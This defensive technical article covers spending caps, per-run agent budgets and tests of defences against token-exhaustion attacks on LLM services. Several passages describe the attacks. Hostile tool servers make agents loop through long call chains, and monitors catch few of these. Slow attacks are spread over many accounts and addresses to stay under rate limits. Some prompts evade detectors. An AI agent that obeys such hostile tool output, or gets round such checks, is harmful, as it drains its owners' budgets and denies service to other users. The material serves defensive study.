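Google introduced a limit of this kind for the Gemini API three months after the project caps. It appeared in the documentation on 23 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Customers in the lowest paid tier can spend $10 in any ten minutes, and those in the two higher tiers can spend $200. The limit applies only to some accounts, depending on their billing history. A customer who exceeds it gets a 429 error and can try again after a short wait.

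In the assumed worst case, the $200 limit would reduce the overshoot from about $21,000 to about $200. This works only if the limiter estimates the cost of requests as they run, because a limiter that relied on billing data would act as late as the cap.

A limit on the spending rate can't replace a monthly cap. Under a limit of $200 every ten minutes, a thief could still spend $28,800 a day, or $864,000 in a 30-day month. A customer with a $2,000 monthly cap would reach it after 100 minutes at that rate and pay at most about $2,200.

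A company can enforce the same kind of limit on its own gateway with a token bucket that counts money and uses reservations and refunds as before. Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The gateway reserves 10.75 cents for a request with 4,000 input tokens and an output cap of 3,500, then returns 7.75 cents if the answer is 400 tokens long. If the bucket holds at most $5 and refills at 50 cents a minute, the customer can spend no more than $10 in any ten minutes.

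A cap in money has an advantage over a cap in tokens when customers can choose between models. TechRadar quotes Google describing an attacker who deliberately selected premium models, which would reach a money cap sooner than a token cap.

The gateway's price list has to be current. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 80% on 30 July. A gateway still using the old price would have counted five times the real cost and cut customers off after they had spent a fifth of their budget. The same entry lists a new fast mode for a larger model at twice the standard price. A gateway that charged those requests at the standard price would count only half their cost.

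None of this helps against a thief who has the provider key and bypasses the gateway. The company should keep that key only on the gateway and also use the provider's own limits.

### What the providers offer

As of late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all let customers set a cap that refuses further requests.

| Provider | Period | What one cap covers | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
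| Google, Gemini API | Month | A project | Requests fail with error 429 |
| Google Cloud | Month | One service in one project | New requests fail, and running ones finish |
| OpenAI's *Spend limits* | Month | An organisation or a project | Requests fail with error 429 |
| Anthropic, Claude API | Month | An organisation or a workspace | Requests fail with error 400 |
| Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* | Day, week or month | A developer | The developer's next request fails with error 429 |

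Many programs treat a 429 error as a request to wait and retry, which is pointless when the spending cap won't reset until next month. OpenAI includes a more specific code with the error, such as "project_spend_limit_exceeded", and client software should check for it and stop retrying.

Google Cloud's caps cover more services than the Gemini project caps. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced them as a public preview on 28 July. For AI services, they take effect "within minutes" because Google Cloud uses fast estimates instead of final costs. Administrators get emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. A companion feature learns each project's normal spending and warns of unusual increases.

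These caps don't stop charges for rented machines and storage, which keep running, or for fixed commitments. If someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so an administrator who lifts it during an attack may remove the protection. Moving the project to another billing account also lifts the cap. Very few people should have permission to do either, particularly since attackers have been seen reading victims' billing pages.

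OpenAI's Changelog lists hard limits as added on 22 July 2026, but customers had used something similar before. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the company's description of its new project caps in *OpenAI*, a note on his weblog. Once a project exceeded its cap, OpenAI said, "subsequent API requests will be rejected".

At some point the caps became alerts. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer set a $1 budget on a test project, exceeded it and received only an email. The customer said OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes later wording that describes budgets as "soft spending thresholds".

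Reports differ on when OpenAI removed its hard spending caps. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one user said that a project had reached $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap, and that caps had worked five days earlier. Another replied that OpenAI had removed them about a year before. Torii, a software vendor, writes that OpenAI removed hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Whichever date is right, a customer who relied on the old caps could have lost them without realising. It's worth occasionally testing a cap on a project with a budget of a dollar or two.

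OpenAI says that enforcement of its current limits isn't instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed the cap. It doesn't give a figure for the delay.

Anthropic sets a spending ceiling for each tier, and a customer's own limit can't be higher than that ceiling. Customers can set separate limits for workspaces, which divide up an organisation's projects, and Anthropic can alert them when a workspace's spending passes chosen amounts. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes an early-access feature that lets software change these limits.

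Anthropic's gateway for company developers checks each developer's cap on every request. This should allow much less overspending than a cap enforced only after billing data arrives, though requests already in progress can still add to the bill.

**Amazon.** Torii also lists AWS among the companies with a new spending control, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence of what the control does. Before relying on it, a customer should check whether it refuses requests or only sends alerts. Bedrock's token quotas limit how fast a customer can spend, but not the monthly total.

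### When an attacker uses the cap to switch off the service

A hard cap gives an attacker another way to deny service. Someone who uses a stolen key to spend $69 a minute of the victim's money reaches a $2,000 monthly cap in 29 minutes, and the victim's product then stops working for everyone. If this happens on the second day of the month, the outage could last four weeks unless someone raises the cap. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic.

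The damage is greatest when all projects share one balance or ceiling. When a prepaid Google account reaches $0, every key in every project linked to it stops working at once. The ceilings for Google's usage tiers also apply to the whole billing account, so a thief who exhausts one through a forgotten test project also takes the main product offline.

The usual answer is to divide the budget into smaller caps. With a monthly budget of $2,000, a company might give its product $1,200, its test system $300 and each of five developers $100. A thief with one developer's key could then spend $100 plus the overshoot, and the product would keep running. A key on a researcher's personal machine, as in METR's case, rarely needs access to the whole budget.

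The smaller caps shouldn't add up to more than the overall cap. If the company gave each developer a $300 cap, those caps would total $3,000, and thieves or careless colleagues could use up the overall budget before the product had spent its share.

Providers differ in how finely customers can divide the budget. At Google, all the keys in a project share its cap, so each developer would need a separate project to have their own cap. *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026) describes a gateway from the web hosting company Vercel that can set a budget for each key, project or team and refuses requests once a budget runs out.

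If an attacker uses the product, the requests arrive with the company's own production key, and a cap on that key affects every customer. The company then needs to enforce a separate cap for each customer on its gateway. At the example service, a $10 monthly cap would allow 18 million output tokens, or 45,000 typical answers. A thief using one customer's key at the full permitted rate would reach the cap in just over four days, and only that customer would lose access.

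Even this doesn't fully solve the problem, since 20,000 fraudulent accounts with $10 each could spend $200,000. The company would still need an overall cap, which enough accounts could exhaust.

A limit on spending per minute gives the owner time to react. If the product can spend no more than $1 a minute, an attacker needs over 33 hours to use up $2,000. An alert at half that amount would leave more than 16 hours to find the cause and delete the key. Without the limit, at $69 a minute, the same alert would leave 14 minutes. A daily cap also shortens the outage, because service returns the next day without anyone intervening.

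For most companies, a hard cap well above normal spending is still the better choice, because the owner can end an outage by raising the cap but may not recover the money after a theft.

### Caps that blocked users by mistake

Spending caps sometimes block requests from customers who haven't reached them. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports that Google refused requests for more than 15 hours although the account page showed ¥9,089 of spending. An OpenAI customer reported a similar problem in *Says hard limit reached despite not being at budget limit*, and another user suggested checking the credit balance and project settings. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

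Some blocks that look like errors may happen because several limits can apply to one request. OpenAI has four: its own ceiling for the customer, the organisation's cap, the project's cap and the prepaid balance. Google lets a customer set one Gemini cap in the developer tool and another in the cloud billing console, and whichever receives the usage data first can block the project everywhere.

Using cost estimates helps a cap respond faster, but it can also make the cap trigger too early. Google Cloud's estimates use list prices and leave out discounts and credits. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore be cut off after spending $800.

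The billing data can also be wrong. PPC Land (2026) reports that a Google billing fault in 2025 left some developers with bills of over $70,000 for services they had never used. A hard cap based on the same data would also have shut down their services.

Google Cloud warns that a service can take up to an hour to work normally after someone lifts a cap. An owner who can't accept that delay should have a second provider ready, with its own budget.

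### A spending cap for the example service

The example service rents its GPUs, so it doesn't have to wait for billing data. Its software can track spending by counting the running replicas every minute and charging each at $4 an hour. Suppose the service normally runs 4 replicas for 16 hours a day and 8 for the other 8 hours, which costs $512 a day. The owner sets a daily cap of $800. When spending reaches the cap, the software lowers the maximum to 4 replicas for the rest of the day and refuses the requests they can't handle.

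An attack that kept 12 replicas busy would reach the spending cap after 16 hours and 40 minutes. The day would cost $917 instead of $1,152, a fairly small saving because the limit on replicas already prevents most of the extra spending.

The daily cap matters more if that limit fails. If an intruder or a mistaken setting raised the maximum to 40 replicas, the service would reach $800 in five hours, and the day would cost $1,104 instead of $3,840. This works only if the cap runs under a separate account from the autoscaler's settings, so that someone who can change one can't automatically change the other.

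## How can an agent that makes hundreds of calls be bounded?

Suppose customers of the example service start using it to run agents, which work through a task by repeatedly calling the model and other software (tools). One run makes 200 calls, each with a 400-token answer. Every prompt is under 16,000 tokens, and every answer finishes well within the output cap and the timeout. The run makes one call at a time, so it uses at most 31.25 tokens a second, below the client's rate limit of 50. It writes 80,000 tokens in total, 200 times as many as a typical request, and nothing prevents it from continuing all day.

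Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent's usual cycle. The model receives the task and calls a tool, such as a web search. The program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model gives its final answer without calling another tool. Anthropic's development kit lets programmers cap the number of turns and the money spent, but both default to "No limit".

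### How resending the history raises the cost

Because most agents resend their whole history at every step, the model has more to read each time. If each step adds t tokens, the model reads about t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second and n × t at the nth. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the total for n steps as

t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the total input. The next table assumes that each step adds 1,000 tokens, 200 of them written by the model. Prices are again $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached input, according to *The Harness Effect* (2026).

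| Steps | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.28 | $0.07 | $0.05 |
| 50 | 1.3 million | $6.38 | $0.86 | $0.25 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $25.25 | $2.98 | $0.50 |
| 200 | 20.1 million | $100.50 | $10.95 | $1.00 |

Caching cuts the input cost of the longest run by almost 90%, but even with caching, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 makes the input cost 3.7 times as high. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that the model processes early text again on every later turn. If a tool returns a 10,000-token web page at step 10 of a 200-step run, the model processes the page 190 times, for a total of 1.9 million tokens.

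An agent can avoid this growth by summarising or dropping old text. In the example service, it must do so after 16 steps, when its history reaches the 16,000-token input limit. A 200-step run then uses about 3.1 million input tokens instead of 20.1 million, but the agent may discard something it needs later.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the token use of eight models that each attempted 500 programming problems four times. Input made up most of the cost even with caching. The most expensive run on a problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many as others on the same task. Accuracy levelled off at moderate cost, and the most expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly with actual use (at most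 0.39) and were usually too low. An owner shouldn't base a budget on the agent's own forecast, though newer models may predict better.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. That is about $3 a minute, so a limit of $20 a minute, low enough to contain many thefts, would not have stopped them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from 21 agent frameworks. Khan found them by searching public fault reports, so the count does not measure how common overruns are.

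### An attack through a chain of tool calls

An attacker can use a tool to increase the number of calls an agent makes. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested tool servers that returned the real result only after the agent had called the same tool several times and written a long text each time. The attacker didn't change the user's question, the model or the agent.

The researchers tested six models on 464 questions from two public collections. Each question normally needs one tool. They ran the agents in a simulator and limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per question, compared with 87 to 1,298 normally. The increase ranged from 65-fold to 658-fold. The model with the 658-fold increase had the shortest normal answers, so the token counts show the damage better than the ratios do.

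Most of the final answers were still correct, so a user would often have noticed only the delay. Depending on the model and the collection, the attack produced both a long chain of calls and a correct answer in 76% to 96% of cases. Without the attack, the agents succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases.

The attack used 100 to 560 times as much energy. It raised peak KV cache use from typically below 1% to 35–74%, and roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines. The output cap limited each answer, but an agent that makes n calls can write up to n times the cap. OverThink, the earlier attack on hidden reasoning, acts within a single answer and averaged at most about 13,000 tokens in the same test.

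Monitors for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks because each call looked like a necessary part of the task. Caps on tokens and tool calls per session limited resource use, but the attack usually still succeeded and used as much of the allowance as possible. The tests used short tasks and a simulator that returned fixed tool results, so the increase in resource use could be smaller for agents whose normal runs are already long.

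### How TokenOps controls a run

Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source system, to control spending per run. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap acts too late to stop a runaway agent, though at some providers the delay is now only minutes.

Microsoft also points out that most gateways count spending by API key, while an agent's run may use several keys, programs and providers. Even a cap that acts instantly blocks every run that uses the key, not just the one stuck in a loop.

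TokenOps tags each call with an identifier for its run. A shared ledger records each call's agent, step and cost. Before a call, a small program around the model client reads the run's spending and applies fixed rules, with no model involved in the decision.

The rules steer a run first and halt it only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run is itself an outage. In Microsoft's example, a research agent keeps searching because its search tool returns garbled text. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with the information it already has. When the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps caps the length of that call's answer. At the budget limit, it halts the run and refuses further calls until a person resumes the run.

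In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost per run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within their cap from 18 to 26. This was a small test by the system's own developer, and a run could count as a success even if its answer was wrong.

### Which limits a run needs

The owner of the example service sets five limits on each run, based on invented logs. In these logs, a typical run takes 10 steps and generates 4,000 tokens, and the 99th percentile is 50 steps and 25,000 tokens.

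| Limit on | What it stops | Example service |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens or money | Any run that costs too much, whatever the reason | 30,000 output tokens |
| Steps | Many short answers with a growing history | 60 |
| Wall-clock time | A run that waits for a tool that never responds | 30 minutes |
| Sub-agents | Agents that start more agents | One level, three at a time |
| Repeated calls | The same request with the same result | A warning after three, a stop after five |

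With these limits, a hostile tool can make a run generate at most 7.5 times as much output as a typical run. The step limit also keeps total input below 960,000 tokens. Generating 30,000 tokens one call at a time takes 16 minutes, which leaves 14 minutes for the tools.

The limit on repeated calls catches a loop early, but it can also stop an agent that is checking whether a long job has finished. The owner could exempt such checks or provide a tool that waits for the job. The limit misses a loop whose results change slightly each time, so that loop runs until it reaches another limit.

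A wall-clock limit suits an unattended job. For an agent that talks with a person, Docker's *Budget* describes a clock that counts only the time the agents spend working, so a run doesn't expire while its user is away.

Sub-agents need a limit on depth because they can multiply at every level. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes an agent program that by default allows five levels of sub-agents, with up to five active under each agent. Without other limits, 3,905 sub-agents could be active at once, compared with 30 at two levels. OpenAI allows one level by default in its coding agent, Codex, and warns that a higher setting can lead to repeated delegation.

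To enforce these limits, a gateway must group calls by run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that caps calls and dollars per session, using an identifier that the agent sends. Its counters expire after an hour by default, so a longer run could get a new allowance. A hostile client could also send a new identifier with every call. The gateway should therefore issue the identifiers itself and still apply the client's ordinary rate limit, which also restricts a client that starts one run after another.

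### Passing a budget to sub-agents

If each of three sub-agents received its own copy of the 30,000-token budget, the run could use 120,000 tokens, including the parent agent's 30,000. Microsoft found this fault in its own test system. Two agents in separate processes each counted its spending from zero, so together they could spend $4 under a $2 cap even though every local check passed.

One remedy is a shared budget that all the agents draw on, as in Docker's agents and Anthropic's *Session budgets*. No agent holds an allowance it doesn't use, but one sub-agent stuck in a loop can use up the whole budget.

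The other remedy is to divide the budget. *Concordat* (2026) presents software that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so that nobody can spend it twice. The rule at every level is

parent's own use + sum of the sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent follows this rule, and retries count against the same budget, the whole tree stays within the original amount. In the example service, the main agent could keep 12,000 tokens and give three sub-agents 6,000 each. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected usage, and returning whatever a sub-agent doesn't use. Each agent also has to pass the remaining time down the chain, as happens with single requests.

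Simple programming errors can defeat either method. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating work. In Khan's test, sub-agents running at the same time checked a shared counter without locking it and overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, they overspent in none of 30 runs.

Checking the total between calls still lets a run go somewhat over its token budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, the system stopped a runaway agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000. Parallel agents may each have a call in progress when the budget runs out. In the example service, four capped answers could add 14,000 tokens, nearly half of the run's budget.

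The gateway can prevent this by reserving the output cap from the run's budget before each call, as it already does with the client's allowance. But reservations tie up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse a call the budget would have covered.

A lost reply can also push a run over its budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a run with a budget for two paid requests, one for each of two workers. Both workers send their requests, but the reply to the first never arrives, so the controller assumes that worker has failed and refunds its allowance. The second worker spends the refund on another request, and then the first worker's request completes after all. The run has now paid for three requests. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain request charged to the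 budget until the system has proof of whether it took effect. If proof never comes, the run loses that part of its budget.

### What should happen to half-finished work

A run may use most of its token budget collecting material and reach the limit before it has written anything. The example service therefore reserves the last 3,500 of the 30,000 tokens for a final answer. Once the run has used the rest, the service stops offering tools and asks the model to report what it has found and what is left to do.

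The model can also plan how to finish if it is given its budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of the remaining budget, shown to the model as it works. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and advises customers to start from the 99th percentile of their tokens per task. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop early.

Ye and Tan tested visible budgets together with hard limits on 70 programming problems. Agents with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with up to six rounds and no token limit. The limited agents solved 52.9% of the problems, and the others solved 60.0%. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

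When a run reaches its cap, a service can pause it or end it. Anthropic's session budgets pause the run and keep its history and files. The session accepts only messages that settle work already in progress, such as a tool's result, and continues if someone raises the cap. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, gave a market research agent a cap of 10 cents. The agent paused at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before it had written anything. When he raised the cap to $5, it resumed from the same point and finished at $1.83. Docker instead ends the run without a prompt to continue, on the grounds that the owner chose the cap deliberately.

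Pausing is better for long work that somebody will review, because a restart would repeat the same steps. The server should release the run's slot and KV cache and store only its text and files, so that paused runs don't use up capacity. A person should look at the last few steps before raising the cap, since a run that was looping will probably loop again. For short or anonymous runs, the example service returns the final report and ends the run.

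Stopping an agent needs more care when it is doing work outside the model, because it might have booked a flight but not yet the hotel, or deleted an old file before saving the new one. The service should refuse new actions, stop the sub-agents' model calls and let any tool that is already changing something finish. It should then list which actions succeeded, which failed and which are uncertain. The agent or a person has to check the uncertain ones before the run resumes, because repeating a payment whose confirmation was lost could charge the customer twice.

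## How well have these defences held up in tests?

Researchers have tested many of these defences against working attacks, though mostly one at a time and on small servers. *Chatter Attack* (November 2026) has the widest comparison, measuring a simulated service without an attack, under attack, and under attack with each of 14 defensive settings.

The service ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters in vLLM on one NVIDIA A800 GPU. A request arrived every 2 to 4 seconds for 50 minutes, about 1,000 in total. One in ten was hostile, and the others were light requests from 200 ordinary accounts. The attacker had 20 accounts spread over five IP addresses.

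| Setting | Average requests running | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 ms | 79 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40 ms | 60 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30 ms | 71 |
| Rate limit for each user | 16.4 | 43 ms | 56 |
| IP blocking, attacker keeps one address | 7.4 | 37 ms | 60 |
| IP blocking, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 | 44 ms | 53 |
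| Detection of repeated text | 9.1 | 40 ms | 59 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31 ms | 68 |
| Early stopping of suspicious answers | 26.0 | 68 ms | 44 |

The other seven settings, which included spending caps, account priorities and a perplexity filter, left between 10.2 and 15.6 requests running.

The attack made the server eight times as busy, but it didn't deny anyone service. Ordinary users waited 18 milliseconds longer for the first token, and the KV cache was only 17% full. The number of running requests therefore shows how much load each defence removed, but it doesn't measure the harm prevented.

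### Why the rate limit did little

The rate limit allowed each user 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute. The attacker's roughly 100 requests, divided evenly among 20 accounts, came to about five each, or one every ten minutes. Each account could have sent requests 200 times as often before reaching the request limit.

The token limit was also too high. An account receiving one answer at a time at 60 tokens a second uses 3,600 tokens a minute, however long the answer is. Even the example service's stricter limit of 50 tokens a second would probably not have blocked these accounts, because a 15,000-token answer every ten minutes averages only 25 tokens a second.

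Spending caps failed for the same reason. Each account had a $5 budget, worth about 100,000 output tokens at the assumed prices, and five answers of 15,000 tokens use only 75,000. IP addresses and accounts were blocked for ten minutes after three consecutive answers of more than 5,000 tokens each. An account that sends one request every ten minutes needs at least 20 minutes to trigger the block, which then lasts about as long as its usual pause between requests.

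Rate limits still have some use, because without one a single account could have sent all the hostile requests in the test, or many more. But the attacker already had enough accounts to stay below the limit. The test shows that a per-client limit does little once an attacker has divided a slow attack among many clients.

### What the output cap achieved

Little's law, used in the example service to work out how many slots a client holds, explains the result for the output cap quite well. Without an attack, 20 requests a minute kept an average of 2.2 slots busy, so each request took about 6.6 seconds. At the measured speed, a hostile request stopped at 8,192 tokens takes about 115 seconds, so two of them a minute keep 3.8 slots busy. Adding the 2.2 slots for ordinary requests gives 6.0, close to the measured average of 6.2.

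The attack therefore stayed within the 8,192-token cap, which permits the remaining load. By the same calculation, a cap of 3,500 tokens would have left about 3.8 requests running.

*Chatter Attack* warns that a lower cap could cut off legitimate reasoning. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because the ordinary traffic consisted of light requests.

### Results that are hard to explain

Some of the other figures don't fit the descriptions of the defences. The repetition detector flagged only ten answers and banned three accounts for ten minutes each. The bans removed 30 of the attacker's 1,000 available account-minutes, or 3%, yet the number of running requests fell by almost half.

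The monitor for excessive reasoning appeared to work as well as the output cap, which is also puzzling because the monitor missed up to 65.6% of the attacks. It used another 7-billion-parameter model to judge each answer's reasoning after the answer had ended, and banned an account after three bad verdicts. If the attacker sent five requests from each account, a 65.6% miss rate would probably lead to bans for fewer than a quarter of the accounts, most of them late in the test.

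With early stopping, the server checked for signs of self-doubt in the text and for long answers, and ended suspicious requests while they were running. Yet the load rose to 26.0. The researchers attribute this to later hostile requests taking the freed capacity. But requests arrived at a steady rate whether or not capacity was free, so ending some of them early should have reduced the load. One possible cause is a fault in how the server cancelled requests.

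The study gives no margins of error for these server measurements. Differences of a few running requests may be due to chance, which probably also explains why address blocking with rotation did slightly worse than no defence. The output cap's result is more credible because a simple calculation predicts it.

### A slow attack that obeys the rate limit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, designed an attack for services that require a minimum interval between a user's requests. The attacker stays within the limit, for example by sending one request every six seconds when the limit is ten a minute, and relies on the length of each answer.

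The test used a private server with an 8-billion-parameter model, four consumer graphics cards and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Each hostile request took about four minutes to process, so roughly 40 were soon running at once. After eight minutes and 80 requests, memory use on the busiest card had doubled to 8 gigabytes, and many requests had failed or timed out.

In their security conference slides for *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the attack cut throughput to about 1% of normal and raised latency by up to 100 times. According to the paper's introduction, these figures come from a server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors receiving five hostile requests a minute, a much larger machine than the one in the detailed results.

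The researchers also tried output caps on the four-card server. A cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but with a cap of 256 the attack still slowed it considerably, and a cap of 1,024 barely helped. They concluded that a cap low enough to stop the attack would ruin the service for honest users.

However, the server was probably just very slow. Generating ten 128-token answers a minute takes 21 tokens a second in total, and ten 256-token answers take 43. If the server could handle only the smaller load, ten legitimate requests a minute for typical 400-token answers would have overwhelmed it too. The model also ran in Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than in serving software such as vLLM. On the example service, ten capped answers a minute would use 29% of one replica's capacity, and the rate limit would stop a single client from requesting that many.

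### Pausing long answers

Li and colleagues tested two further defences with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend processors, again at ten hostile requests a minute. One checked answers for repeated four-token sequences and ended those that contained too many. The server still collapsed after only a few dozen hostile requests, because the long answers repeated ideas in different words, which the check did not detect. Checking every answer also reduced throughput from the start.

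The other defence was a scheduler based on the Virtual Token Counter. It paused each request after a set number of output tokens, such as 1,024, saved the request's state and moved it to the back of the queue. The pauses are an important addition because the published Virtual Token Counter lets an answer finish once it has started. This scheduler kept the service available against one attacker.

This also meant repeated interruptions for honest users who needed long answers. Li and colleagues also warn that several attackers could fill the queue together. In that case, pausing an answer shares out the server's time, but only a limit on the whole answer reduces the total work.

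### Lowering a suspect's priority and token budget

A service can also respond to suspicious behaviour by serving a client later and allowing it shorter answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, tested this approach. After each answer, their system compares its running time, memory use, GPU activity and length with those of past ordinary requests. It then adjusts the client's reputation score. The clients with the highest scores go first, and the score also sets how much each may write:

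token budget = minimum + (score ÷ starting score) × (maximum − minimum).

The minimum budget for an answer is twice the average answer length. On the example service, where answers average 400 tokens and have a maximum of 3,500, a client with its full starting score would get a budget of 3,500 tokens, a client with half that score would get 2,150, and a client with a score of zero would get 800. Once an answer passes its budget, the server makes the end marker more likely instead of stopping the answer at once.

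The researchers tested six models on one to eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with ten honest users who sent five requests each. Against three existing attacks, the system caught at least 98% of hostile requests on average. It generally completed honest requests at more than four times the rate of a first-come, first-served server.

The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The test server handled one request at a time, so an honest user waited for every long answer ahead in the queue. Continuous batching already removes most of that wait when slots and memory are free.

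Limiting answer length contributed a lot. When the researchers switched off the limit on two of the models, the server took 1.3 to 3.6 times as long to process the same requests. This benefit depends less on serving one request at a time, because shorter answers reduce the amount of work.

Calculating the scores took less than a hundredth of a second per round, but serving requests in the new order could slow the system down. Without any attack, the system took 67% longer to finish the requests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than when it served them in order of arrival. On the other five models, it took between 20% less and 5% more time.

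### How many alarms are false?

On one model, Mistral 7B, 5% to 7% of the requests that PD3F flagged as attacks were harmless. This share depends heavily on how common attacks are. If half of all requests are hostile, and a detector catches every one with 5% of its alarms false, it flags about 5.3% of harmless requests. If only one request in 100 were hostile, the same detector would raise about five false alarms for every real one.

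A false alarm does less harm if it only lowers a client's priority than if it blocks the request, because the client still gets an answer, though it may be slow or shortened. However, the system uses completed answers to score clients, so an attacker's first request runs with a full budget, and every new account starts with a clean record.

PD3F was also less effective against a later attack. *Chatter Attack* tested the defence on school mathematics problems, for which the model's answers normally averaged 424 tokens. The attack raised the average to 13,346, and PD3F reduced it to 6,698, still about 16 times the normal length. Against a version of the attack that needs no access to the model's internals, PD3F shortened the average answer by only 18%.

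### Refusing suspicious requests

In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recognise hostile requests before the model runs. Their system compares each request with a collection of known attacks, searches it for known hostile fragments, and finally uses a separate language model, the guard model, to judge whether it is hostile. It refuses the request if any check flags it. When an attack gets through, other programs identify which part of the text caused the long answer, add it to the collection and, if the attack is of a new kind, rewrite the guard model's instructions.

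The researchers used four existing types of attack and ordinary questions from five public collections. They measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of refused requests that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile requests that the system refuses. A perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives the results with Llama 2 as the protected model.

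| Attack text | Perplexity filter | Guard model alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable instructions (AutoDoS) | 36.5% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Meaningless tokens (GCG-DoS) | 96.1% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Meaningless tokens (RL-GOAL) | 99.2% | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| A mixture (EOGen) | 95.8% | 81.3% | 95.3% |

The perplexity filter failed on readable attacks. In the PD3F study, AutoDoS prompts had a perplexity of about 3.5, while ordinary prompts scored between 11.6 and 15.6. Because the attack text was more predictable than real users' questions, any upper threshold low enough to block the attacks would also have blocked ordinary prompts.

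SHIELD's F1 scores are high, but they don't measure how often it flags honest requests. The researchers chose the threshold for the comparison with known attacks so that it raised no false alarms in a set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 were harmless, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3%. At 20 honest requests a second, that rate would mean refusing 36 a minute.

The checks also take time: 97 milliseconds for the comparison with known attacks, 63 for the search for fragments and 1,600 for the guard model. The system can refuse a known attack quickly, but a legitimate request has to pass all three checks, which delays its first token by about 1.8 seconds. At 20 requests a second, the guard model would be processing about 32 requests at any moment, which takes extra computing capacity. It also needs a tight output cap, because an attacker can make it reason at length too.

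Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that once SHIELD has learned an attack, it can refuse the same attack from any account, which is an advantage over scoring individual clients. They didn't test how much load this would take off a busy server, or how well SHIELD works against an attacker who studies it and rewrites each request to pass.

*ReasoningBomb* suggests that such an attacker could succeed. Its prompts are short and read like normal questions. They passed input checks 99.8% of the time and combined input and output checks 98.4% of the time. SHIELD wasn't among the detectors tested.

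### How the results compare

| Study | Largest server on which it tested defences | Hostile traffic | What worked | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatter Attack* | 7 billion parameters, one GPU | 10% of requests, 20 accounts | Output cap | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, eight processors | 10 requests a minute | Pausing long answers | Interrupted long answers |
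| Zhang and colleagues | 72 billion parameters, up to eight GPUs | Three existing attacks | Lower priority and shorter answers | Up to 67% more processing time without an attack |
| Sivaroopan and colleagues | No test under load | Four existing attacks | Refusing recognised attacks | About 1.8 seconds per request |

The studies used different models, loads and measures of success, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A survey by Zhang and colleagues finds the field fragmented by inconsistent terms and assumptions about attackers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists standard benchmarks for these attacks among the work still to be done.

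Even so, the evidence is strongest for limits on how much the model writes. The output cap removed about three quarters of the extra load in *Chatter Attack*, and shorter answers saved much of the time in PD3F. Neither method requires the server to identify an attack correctly, although PD3F chooses whose answers to shorten based on who seems to be attacking.

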